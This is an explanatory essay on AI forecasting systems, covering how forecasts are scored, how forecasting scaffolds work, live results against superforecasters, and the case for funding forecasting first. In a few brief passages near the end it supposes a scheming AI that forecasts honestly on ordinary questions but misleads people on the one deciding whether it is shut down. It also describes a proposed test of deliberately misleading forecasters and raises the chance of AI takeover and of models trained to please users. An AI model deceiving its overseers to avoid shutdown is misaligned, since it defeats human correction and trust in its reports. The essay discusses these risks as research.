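# AI forecasting as the first epistemic tool to accelerate: the case and the evidence

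## What AI forecasting systems are and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting uses artificial intelligence to estimate the probability of future events, such as a company going public by March or two countries being at war next year. Most current systems run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can read news reports and reason about them in words. An AI forecaster is one of these models, usually combined with a search tool and other software.

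AI forecasters are one kind of epistemic AI tool, meaning an AI system that helps people form accurate beliefs or make better-informed decisions. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of rapid AI progress, compares several such tools by how easily anyone can check them. If a forecasting tool gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting until June, anyone can check in June whether it lasted. A fact-checking tool might trace a rumour about a drug trial back to the trial's own records. There is a fact to find, but most users will have to trust the tool's interpretation of the evidence. A third tool might help someone think about whether a computer program could be conscious. That question lacks ground truth, an independent standard for marking an answer right or wrong. Forethought's *Project ideas* notes that several areas of philosophy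 have few objective standards of correctness.

Some researchers favour deliberately accelerating chosen epistemic tools by putting money, data or effort into them, so that they arrive sooner than they would through general AI progress and the market. Forecasting is a leading candidate, largely because forecasts can be checked against actual outcomes. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* lists it first among epistemic applications.

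The forecasting discussed here is mostly judgmental. A weather service can calculate the chance of rain by feeding measurements into equations, and an economist can fit a curve to sixty years of inflation figures. Those methods need a theory of how the system behaves or a long, regular record of it, and many important events have neither. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a continuously updated test of AI forecasters, gives the example of someone using a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years. A judgmental forecaster gathers evidence relevant to such a question, including how often similar things have happened and what has changed lately, then weighs it and states a number. The line between judgmental and statistical forecasting isn't sharp, because an AI forecaster can also run a statistical model, and ForecastBench itself includes questions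 about the weather, such as whether the French town of Abbeville will be warmer on some future date than on the day of the forecast.

### How a question opens, closes and resolves

A forecast can be scored only if all sides agreed beforehand on what would count as a yes. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores the forecasts of thousands of people, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. It suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, an annual report on political rights and civil liberties. Few people would dispute the answer to that question, but it is rather different from what a person worried about collapse wanted to know. Question writers constantly face this tradeoff between precision and relevance.

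Karger and colleagues reproduce a typical Metaculus question: will the Cavendish, the banana sold in nearly every Western supermarket, account for less than half of the world's banana exports before 2035? A fungus is killing Cavendish plants. The question opened on 13 November 2018 and closes on 31 December 2034, and forecasters can revise their predictions as often as they like until then. It resolves Yes if the Cavendish share falls below 50% in any year from 2018 to 2034, which could happen early, but it can resolve No only once the 2034 figures are available. In July 2024, the Metaculus crowd put the chance of Yes at 48%.

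Resolving a question means settling it by its stated rule once the outcome is clear. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do this. They instead mark a question Ambiguous when they can't establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question was faulty or one of its assumptions failed. Questions marked either way are not scored. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which reports on a tournament for AI forecasters held from January to April 2026, lists 30 annulled questions out of 327.

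A question can also resolve on schedule but produce misleading scores. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the question resolved No because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Anyone who had forecast 95% got a terrible score despite being right about the launch.

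A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another occurs, such as the probability of a recession given that the central bank cuts interest rates. If the bank doesn't cut rates, Metaculus annuls the question. A causal forecast is an estimate of how an outcome would change if someone took an action, all else equal. The two can suggest opposite effects. Central banks often cut rates because a recession seems likely, so recessions may well be more common after cuts even if each cut makes a recession less likely.

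Writing forecasting questions was slow work for skilled people until recently, but much of it is now automated. ForecastBench generates questions by filling in templates from public data, as with the Abbeville temperatures, for eight dates between one week and ten years away. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions for October to December 2025 from news articles and company revenue forecasts, and to resolve them.

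### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts. For each question, it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The overall score is the average across all the questions, and lower is better.

Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

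The squaring matters because a simpler rule, giving forecasters as many points as the probability they put on what actually happened, would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Under the simpler rule, a forecaster who says 17% earns 0.72 points on average, and one who says 5% earns 0.80.

The Brier score doesn't. Take a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to look decisive, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, and no better than she would expect from answering 50%. This holds for any belief *p*. The expected score from saying *f* is

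*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f* ² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

and the last term, the price of saying something other than what one believes, vanishes only when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), does not depend on *f*. If *p* is the true chance, this term is also the best score anyone can expect. For a coin toss it is 0.25, so an expert and a novice who both say 50% get the same score. For tomorrow's sunrise it is practically zero. A Brier score of 0.10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions, and comparing forecasters who answered different questions can easily mislead. ForecastBench estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores accordingly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports an adjusted score of 0.081 for its best human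 forecasters, which is 68% of the way from 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, to a perfect zero.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast cannot show this, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% events should fail to happen about three times in ten.

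Poor calibration can make a forecaster's score much worse. If the events a forecaster calls 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, those forecasts average a Brier score of 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. Someone who knows a great deal about the subject can still score this badly by being overconfident.

Good calibration, however, is easy to achieve. In the spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A program that answered 33% to every one of them would have been perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would have been 0.22, hardly better than answering 50% every time, because it couldn't tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score reflects both skills, so it is a better overall measure than calibration alone.

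### The head-to-head score

To compare AI forecasters with people, Metaculus uses a different measure, a logarithmic head-to-head score. It rates one forecaster or team against another on the same questions. If a question resolves Yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first team's probability to the second's. If it resolves No, the score uses the probabilities they gave to No. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a positive score means the first did better.

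Suppose the AI team gives an event an 80% chance and the human team gives it 70%. If the event happens, the AI team scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about +13. If it doesn't, the AI team scores 100 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about −41. An average of −10 over many questions would mean the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about a tenth less probability than the human team did.

Because both teams face the same questions, differences in question difficulty mostly stop affecting the comparison. However, the logarithmic score heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains almost nothing if the event happens but loses 230 points on the head-to-head scale if it doesn't. In the second case, the Brier score barely changes, from 0.98 to 1.00. A system that is usually excellent but occasionally certain and wrong can therefore look fine on the Brier score and poor on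 the head-to-head score. Metaculus limits these losses by refusing yes-or-no forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

### Crowds and superforecasters

These comparisons usually represent humans by the median forecast of a group, which is harder to beat than most of the group's members. Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, they score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117, against 0.09 for the median forecast of 70%. The person who said 90% beats the median. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81, an average of 0.517, against 0.49 for the median, and the person who said 90% comes last. To beat the median over hundreds of questions, a forecaster has to be on the right side of it repeatedly, and few people are. According to Metaculus, its crowd forecast has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

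This works because people have different information and different biases, so many of their errors cancel. If the whole group errs in the same direction, the median does too. Language models trained on much the same text may well share mistakes, so builders often mix models from different companies. One open-source entrant in the spring 2026 tournament included xAI's model Grok because Grok's forecasts correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

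Some people consistently beat the crowd. In the early 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on world affairs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers, picked out the most accurate few per cent and called them superforecasters. They stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. Metaculus credits Tetlock's work with showing that pooled forecasts could beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. The term "superforecaster" now covers anyone picked for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters as the human standard for ForecastBench. Metaculus similarly picks its "Pro Forecasters" based on their record on the site.

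### Inside an AI forecaster

Using an AI forecaster is a little like using a slow, expensive chatbot. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one interpreted the ambiguous wording. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can score the three forecasts before 2040 unless the rate halves sooner.

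The software that directs such a system is its scaffold. It manages the searches, splits up the question and combines several forecasts into one. People in the field call the general-purpose model underneath, as its maker supplies it, the base model. (Elsewhere in machine learning the phrase has a narrower meaning, a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions.)

A scaffold can be very simple. Metaculus's own bots search the news, put the results into a prompt of about thirty lines, get five forecasts from the model and combine them. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the question could resolve No and one way it could resolve Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

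The system built by the company Cassi does much more. In July 2026 it led ForecastBench's open leaderboard, statistically level with superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes its method as of January 2026. The architecture has changed little since, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One question ForecastBench used in September 2025 was whether the CDC, the US public health agency, would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu in the United States before 1 January 2026. The steps below apply Cassi's method to that question, with illustrative details.

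1. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions. How many cases has the CDC counted so far? Does the virus pass easily from person to person? It then writes search queries for each.
2. A commercial search service fetches pages, and a filter drops whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Last week's CDC bulletin stays, and an old article about egg prices goes.
3. Several models read what is left and forecast separately. Cassi used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, in the run that Bastani and colleagues describe. One might say 1% and the other 6%.
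4. Another model reads the reasoning behind those forecasts and produces a single number. If the 6% came from misreading the threshold as 1,000 cases, this model has a chance to notice and settle near 1%. A plain average would have given 3.5%.
5. If the question comes from a forecasting platform, as this one does, the system compares its answer with the current crowd forecast or market price. When the two are far apart, a model reviews the answer and may change it.

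A forecast that has gone through that last step contains some human judgment, so its accuracy can't be credited entirely to the AI. It is also unclear how much the rest of the system adds. In the same round, xAI gave Grok only the question and its standard search and programming tools, averaged eight forecasts, and tied with Cassi.

Other designs leave more of the research to the model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which the model chooses each search based on the results of earlier ones.

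Builders run backtests to find out whether a change to the scaffold helped without waiting months for questions to resolve. In a backtest, the system answers questions that have already resolved and is meant to see only what people knew before the outcome. Information about the outcome can still reach the system, a problem called leakage. An article from before the event may carry a later correction or a link to a later headline, and the model may have learned the answer in training. *AIA Forecaster*, which calls the problem foreknowledge bias, reports that enforcing the cutoff date is surprisingly hard. ForecastBench avoids leakage by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet, but its scores take longer to arrive.

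## The argument for developing forecasting first

The argument for funding AI forecasting before other epistemic tools appears across several essays, most of them from Forethought, and has five premises.

1. When AI is advancing quickly, getting a tool a few months earlier can matter a lot. The record of AI progress, and of people's attempts to forecast it, indicates how much can change in that time.
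2. Extra money, data or effort can change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Backtests and training experiments show how much better a forecasting system gets when someone works on it.
3. Events eventually settle most forecasts, so developers can train and compare systems on results, and users can judge a system by its record. Live tournaments test this for questions that resolve within months. Questions about 2040 need other methods.
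4. Better forecasts would improve decisions about AI. That depends on whether AI forecasters can handle the conditional and causal questions that decision-makers face, and on whether decision-makers listen.
5. Deliberate acceleration would produce something that companies and general AI progress wouldn't produce anyway. Comparisons between specialised forecasting systems and ordinary models bear on this, as does the amount companies already invest.

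If all five hold, funders have a good reason to accelerate forecasting, but not yet to put it first. A fact-checker might also improve decisions and be worth more if it came a few months sooner. The case for putting forecasting ahead of other tools depends mostly on its scoring, which sets it apart.

Few people, if any, have defended the stronger conclusion in print. Forecasting comes first in the table of epistemic applications in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, but the table only lists promising examples. The essay also recommends tools that help people negotiate and tools against particular dangers, such as screening systems that stop people from synthesising new viruses. Benjamin Todd's *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* mentions forecasting alongside an AI "decision coach" and techniques for getting truthful answers from models.

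The nearest thing to a ranking comes from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* invited applications until February 2026 for work on AI forecasting and on "AI for sound reasoning", which includes fact-checkers and tests of whether models flatter their users. The funder planned to give out $8–10 million and expected to support more projects in forecasting than in sound reasoning. Its staff were more confident about their vision for forecasting, though they said they might well reverse this view. Their confidence in how to pursue forecasting also doesn't mean they thought it the most valuable area. Later that February, the funder began winding down its Forecasting Fund and told applicants to expect fewer grants than it had announced. It still makes some forecasting grants through its other funds.

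### Why a few months might matter

Nobody is likely to bring an important AI application forward by decades, because so much money is already going into AI. Forethought thinks efforts to speed up an application will sometimes bring it forward by only weeks or months, particularly if it is obviously lucrative or fashionable. The gain could be many months or even years for applications that few people have an incentive to build.

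Getting a tool slightly earlier is worth more when progress is fast. In a 2025 podcast, Lizka Vaintrob, who wrote the essay with Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives the example of people negotiating a treaty with the help of AI. If their software gets a major upgrade once a year, getting the upgrade a month early is a modest advantage. But if upgrades of that size came every month, negotiators who were a month behind would have tools as outdated as year-old ones are now.

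A few months could also change which of two capabilities comes first. Suppose AI systems that can help a terrorist design a virus will arrive in June 2028, and forecasting systems good enough to give convincing warning of them will arrive in August. Bringing the forecasting systems forward by three months would move the warning to May, a month before the danger. The same three months would matter much less if the forecasting systems were due in 2030, when they would still come too late, or in 2027, when they would be in time anyway.

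Nobody knows these dates, so the benefit is a matter of probability. If the forecasting systems are equally likely to arrive in any month from two years before the dangerous ones to two years after, a three-month gain reverses the order in three cases out of 48, or about 6% of the time. That chance may well be worth pursuing if it helps to prevent a pandemic, but claiming it is much weaker than claiming that acceleration would put the safeguard first. A warning in May also leaves very little time to act before June.

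### What better forecasts could change

Todd expects very capable AI to force people to make hard judgment calls, some of them very quickly. Examples include how likely a new system is to be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers didn't intend, and how deploying it would affect the economy. If a century of technological progress happened in under five years, even slightly better judgment on such questions could be extremely valuable.

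In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that if AI systems seize control from humans, it will probably be because people underestimated the risk, since almost nobody in power wants this to happen. His probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he could count on people having reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

That is a large effect, but it comes from people *holding* accurate beliefs, and publishing an accurate forecast doesn't ensure that they will. The head of an AI company would have to read the forecast, believe it over the advice of colleagues who want to launch, and then act on it while competitors carry on. Acting on it might be easier if the competitors trusted the same forecaster. Forethought suggests that AI systems with strong general track records could help rival parties agree on what to expect. A company's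 private forecasting team could hardly provide that benefit.

### How to accelerate a forecasting tool

Forethought's 2025 essay describes four ways to speed up an AI application: better data and tests, better scaffolds and further training, more computing power, and removing obstacles to adoption. One attraction is that people can do most of this without anyone's permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous application often requires broad agreement.

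Leakage makes past events hard to use for training forecasting models, just as it does for backtesting them. Vaintrob suggests collecting dated records of obscure events, such as developments in a small city, that are less connected to everything else the model has read. Forethought's 2026 article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, favours the more thorough solution of training models only on text written before a strict cutoff date. Researchers could then ask a model whose knowledge ends in 2015 about events in 2020 and see which methods of reasoning worked.

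This would require establishing when each document was written. Finnveden proposes feeding a model its training data in chronological order, which would produce a series of models with different cutoffs. But a company would have to commit to that order before starting an expensive training run, and it is unlikely to unless smaller trials have shown that the order doesn't make the model worse.

Improving scaffolds is quicker. Vaintrob recalls research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, which found that fine-tuning, scaffolding and better prompts could produce gains equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much computing power in training. If developers increased training compute fivefold every year, they would need between one and about two years to match those gains through compute alone. The research dates from 2023 and concerned AI tasks in general, so it shows that such gains are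 possible, but not that a forecasting scaffold delivers them.

The other two methods, directing computing power to forecasting and removing barriers to its adoption, depend on persuading people. As AI systems take over more research and development, whoever controls the computing power will largely decide which applications improve fastest. An AI company could assign thousands of automated researchers to forecasting or to something else. A finished tool may still need a simpler interface or a trusted brand before anyone uses it. A ministry that can't send confidential questions to an outside server, for example, needs a version with stronger privacy protections, even if the existing one is accurate.

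### Work that the next model makes obsolete

The fourfold scheme does not cover how long any of these improvements would last. Finnveden expects much of the work that improves AI forecasting in the short run to stop mattering within a couple of years, for two reasons.

General methods that take advantage of more computing power tend eventually to beat methods that build in human knowledge, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. A developer might spend months perfecting a scaffold that makes a model look up how often similar events have happened, list recent changes, and then adjust its estimate. A later model may do all this unprompted and skip the steps it doesn't need. Finnveden doubts that future forecasting systems will follow a series of hard-coded steps at all. If that's right, refining a sequence like Cassi's may have little lasting value.

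The other reason is that industry will do some things better. AI companies have huge incentives to build agents that can work on long tasks and navigate websites. Forecasting systems will benefit from those agents, but a small non-profit has nothing to gain by trying to build them first.

Finnveden therefore favours projects that become more useful as computing power grows. The main example is having AI systems write and resolve forecasting questions, which could supply enormous amounts of training data. Good benchmarks also qualify, because developers may keep trying to beat them for years. This advice has become somewhat dated since 2024, because FutureSearch's AI agents have already written and resolved thousands of questions. A funder would now have to ask what more is needed.

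Vaintrob is less worried about obsolescence. A scaffold that GPT-6 will make pointless could still be very useful in the months before GPT-6 comes out, especially if there is a crisis in that time. Some gains may also compound, since a better forecasting tool could produce useful data sooner or help automate forecasting research, which would speed up the development of its replacement. Finnveden agrees that short-lived projects have some value, since the people involved acquire skills and an impressive demonstration might persuade AI companies and governments to invest. But he is only "somewhat" keen on demonstrations, because people may judge AI by how clever it seems in general and ignore forecasting benchmarks.

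Neither of them argues that accuracy should take priority over everything else. Finnveden writes mostly about improving AI's abilities, but says this is an accident of how the essay came about. He considers it no less important to help spread information from AI systems and help people trust it to the right degree.

Another risk is that teaching a model to forecast could make it better at planning and research generally, and so speed up the AI progress that forecasts are supposed to help people manage. Coefficient Giving considered this risk and judged its programme more likely to help than harm, partly because the sums were small and most of the work would build on existing models. That reasoning gets weaker as the sums get larger. Todd sensibly distinguishes finding out when existing models' answers are truthful from building new frontier models designed to forecast, which seems riskier.

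### How mistakes come to light

Suppose an AI forecaster gives fifty events an 80% chance each, and only 25 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.34, worse than if it had always answered 50%. Eloquent explanations would not change that score, even if readers loved them. Developers can see that something is wrong, and they can train the model by rewarding reasoning that leads to better scores. Programming has benefited from similar feedback. According to Forethought, AI agents have become so good at writing code partly because developers can readily find out whether the code works.

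Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a chatbot that talks about its feelings is conscious. The system replies that the question confuses having experiences with being able to report on one's own internal states, that only the second matters in practice, and that the chatbot can do it. The user may feel that a hard problem has become simple. The distinction is a good one, but the system gave no argument for its claim that only the second matters. That claim could be badly wrong, and no later event will reveal the error as it would for a forecast.

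According to Forethought, the difficulty is telling whether a conceptual clarification is really clarifying or merely satisfying. People are poor judges of this at the time. If developers train a model on users' ratings, it will learn to produce the feeling of insight whether or not the insight is real, and more training will make it better at this. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.

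Paying philosophers to grade the answers would help, but it would be slow and expensive, and philosophers disagree. Developers could have another AI system grade them, but they would need a way to know that the grader's own subtle errors shrink rather than accumulate over successive rounds of training. The stakes could be very high. Forethought imagines humans handing over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating ones that are.

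Tracking misinformation falls somewhere in between. Forethought thinks forecasting is the one of the three that automated research can probably improve without severe ground-truth problems.

People can exaggerate an AI's forecasting ability even when forecasts are scored. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) claimed that their bot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, outperformed experienced human forecasters. Other people disputed this, but the claim could be tested by giving the bot new questions and waiting for the outcomes, which wouldn't settle a claim that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

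The advantage is real but limited to questions that resolve often enough and soon enough. If events that a system calls 70% likely happen 60% of the time, it takes roughly 80 resolved questions before the shortfall is twice what chance would typically produce. A busy tournament can supply that many in a few months, but wars between nuclear powers are too rare for forecasts of them to be checked this way.

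Forecasting accuracy is much harder to measure for rare events. Suppose a system gives a 0.1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters when the true chance of each is 1%, understating the danger tenfold. There is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the system earns an almost perfect Brier score and beats a rival that gave the correct 1%. Finnveden similarly argues that a developer can readily tell whether a powerful new technology works, but that it is much harder to tell whether someone correctly forecast the chance that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

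Scoring also tests only the probability, not the explanation that comes with it. Coefficient Giving observes that a record of accuracy often isn't enough to convince decision-makers, so it wants AI forecasters to explain their reasoning as well. That makes sense, but an explanation, like a piece of philosophy, can be pleasing and wrong. If a minister accepts a forecast because the explanation is persuasive, the scoring provides little protection.

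### Trust that a tool hasn't earned

Forethought's 2026 article warns that people may settle on the wrong tools. A tool that arrives early attracts users, and its popularity makes it seem trustworthy. If people also ask it which sources and tools to rely on, it may recommend itself. Someone with a political agenda could build such a tool on purpose. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre product will arrive first and that its owner will have a commercial reason to talk down the alternatives.

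Forethought's main concern about misinformation trackers is that once AI can do most of the development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a convincing one. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Forethought therefore concludes that it may be urgent to start on these tools and get people using them early. It expresses no such urgency about forecasting, where a newcomer with a better system can publish its scores, and an impressive record should help with adoption.

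However, a good record can also lead people to trust a system too much. Someone who has seen a system do well on hundreds of three-month questions may trust its forecasts about 2040, although those successes may be weak evidence of its skill at forecasting that far ahead. A good record also can't rule out deliberate deception. An AI system with its own aims could forecast honestly on thousands of ordinary questions and mislead people on the one that determines whether they shut it down.

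Finnveden suggests testing directly whether AI systems can mislead people about the future. One team would train systems to be as subtly misleading as possible about events in the coming months, and researchers would see whether people taking the systems' advice noticed. If those people made terrible forecasts, it would be prudent to assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about anything further in the future. It could probably also mislead them about the near future in rare situations where it recognised that the stakes were high.

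A forecaster that enough people trusted could make its own forecasts come true. If it gave a bank a 90% chance of failing, customers might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail, and the forecast would score well. Forethought regards this as a distant problem, since AI forecasters would need to be very widely trusted before it became serious.

### Is the easiest tool to score the one to accelerate?

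One objection is that the argument for forecasting rests on its being easy to measure, and what is easiest to measure may not be the most valuable or the most in need of help.

Coefficient Giving points out that when a candidate's chance of winning an election moves from 45% to 60%, most people learn nothing about what to do. More valuable forecasts are often harder to score. Todd's question about whether a new AI system is aligned, for example, might not resolve for years, and people might still disagree about the answer afterwards. Other important questions, such as what makes a mind conscious, aren't forecasting questions.

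Defenders of forecasting can reply that the easy questions are useful for practice. Finnveden hopes that researchers will find out which kinds of argument work on questions that resolve within a year, and then apply the lessons to longer ones. Long-range track records can help show whether the lessons carry over. They may carry over for slow-moving matters like population growth but not for the effects of a new technology, which are what people worried about AI most need to know.

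The worry that forecasting doesn't need charitable funding is harder to answer. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to concentrate on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly worth money, and to neglect subtler faults that don't hurt sales, such as mild flattery, which tends to please customers. This gives charities a good reason to fund tests of whether AI flatters people, but a poor one to fund more accurate forecasts, which are easy to measure and worth a great deal of money to anyone trading in shares or oil. Forethought concedes in its 2026 article that the appetite for investment in forecasting "probably already exists".

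General progress has been quick, too. Coefficient Giving's request for proposals suggested that leading models might match superforecasters before 2030 without specialised design. Cassi's system matched them by July 2026, and xAI's much simpler entry had earlier tied with Cassi's.

The market may still neglect forecasting for people who can't pay much, on questions that nobody trades. Vaintrob mentions government officials, who don't spend heavily on technology, and public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. An investment fund will buy a forecast of next quarter's chip sales, but it has little reason to publish a careful estimate of whether inspectors could detect a secret data centre, even if that estimate would help several governments negotiate better. Todd proposes that a company could begin in finance, where it would gain money and credibility, and also offer political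 leaders a free version, so that they were already used to it when a huge decision about AI came up.

Some of the neglected work also has to happen early. Researchers may be able to test future models on the events of 2026 by training them only on older material, but human participants will already know about those events. Experiments on how people forecast with AI assistance therefore need questions whose answers are still unknown, and if those questions take three years to resolve, more computing power can't shorten the wait.

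A rough way to compare tools is to multiply how many months sooner a given sum would deliver each one, the value of having it for a month, and the project's chance of success. Suppose the money would bring forecasting forward by two months and a tool for conceptual research by a year. Forecasting would then have to do six times better on the other two factors combined. It might, because a project to build a trustworthy AI philosopher could easily fail or, worse, fail without anyone noticing. But if investors are already keen on forecasting, even two months may be optimistic for a project that only makes a bot slightly more accurate. A funder who accepts the rest of the argument would probably gain more time by paying for dated training data, or for forecasts on questions that no investor will pay to have answered.

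## Live tournaments: how accurate AI forecasters are against people

The case for starting with forecasting relies on accuracy scores, and the most trustworthy scores come from live tournaments. Forecasters there have to answer before the outcome exists, so leaked answers can't help them. Some developers have claimed to match human experts based on backtests, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own research, gives reasons to distrust such claims.

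Most of the live evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, and Metaculus, which runs a series called FutureEval and an open contest called the Metaculus Cup. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within a few months, and any lead either side had could be explained by luck.

### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

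Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. Dataset questions are built from templates and cover things like share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from Metaculus and three similar platforms, where people are already forecasting or betting on the answer. Each market question includes the crowd's probability, or price, from ten days before the forecasts are due.

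The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill. To forecast whether a share price will be higher in a month, it helps to check how often it has risen over past months, which language models can do quickly. Market questions more often concern one-off events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia, an example from *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026).

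ForecastBench's human standard is still the median forecasts that the 39 superforecasters made on 21 July 2024, for a single set of questions that included 90 market questions. Current AI systems have answered none of those questions, so the comparison depends entirely on ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty.

On market questions, ForecastBench makes this adjustment by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives an event a 60% chance and a forecaster gives it 70%. If the event happens, the market scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.09, for an adjusted score of −0.07 (lower is still better). If the probabilities were 97% and 99% instead and the event happened, both scores would be nearly zero, so the forecaster would get almost no credit for an easy question.

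By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's published data, reports that the superforecasters' average score on those questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score was the difference, −0.0173.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them. The institute tested its adjustments on simulated tournaments, in which it knew how good each forecaster was. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, against 0.64 for a ranking by plain Brier scores. The simulations can't show whether the adjustment still works when humans and AI models make their forecasts two years apart.

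### From a clear human lead to a near tie

In the first ForecastBench paper, superforecasters were clearly ahead of the best language model on a shared set of 200 questions. The gap then shrank steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.117. A preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, which left it 0.017 behind the superforecasters. These scores combine both kinds of question and are adjusted for difficulty, with the average difficulty added back. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

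It happened a little sooner. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the superforecasters at least as far ahead as they were about 41% of the time.

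Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. All three are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so they also count as indistinguishable from the humans, but they are weaker evidence of parity than Cassi's. A p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence that the humans were still somewhat better, with too little data to confirm it.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named system to do so. Its adjusted score in August was −0.0220, so its lead was 0.0047. The intervals that Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each score, so the lead is less than half its standard error. The superforecasters could easily have come out ahead on a different set of 57 questions.

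A forecaster's published score on ForecastBench's market questions can fall over several months even if their forecasts haven't changed. ForecastBench now reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that in April the superforecasters led the nearest AI entrant by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score was still −0.0173. Their index fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back in before calculating it, and that average rose by 37% as harder questions resolved. The gap between two forecasters on the same day is still meaningful.

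According to Harford, the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the overall index in mid-September, and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Members of the public averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored slightly above 61. Harford notes that even 68.9 is much closer to coin-flipping than to omniscience.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. New forecasts will also take time to score. A third of the market questions from July 2024 were still unscored two years later.

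### FutureEval: ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus compares bots with current human forecasts every season. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten of the site's Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the Pros didn't answer, and the top ten became the bot team. It then compared the two teams on the 99 shared questions, usually by taking each team's median forecast. If Metaculus had instead picked the ten bots that did best on the shared questions, it would have selected them partly for luck on those questions, which would have inflated the team's score.

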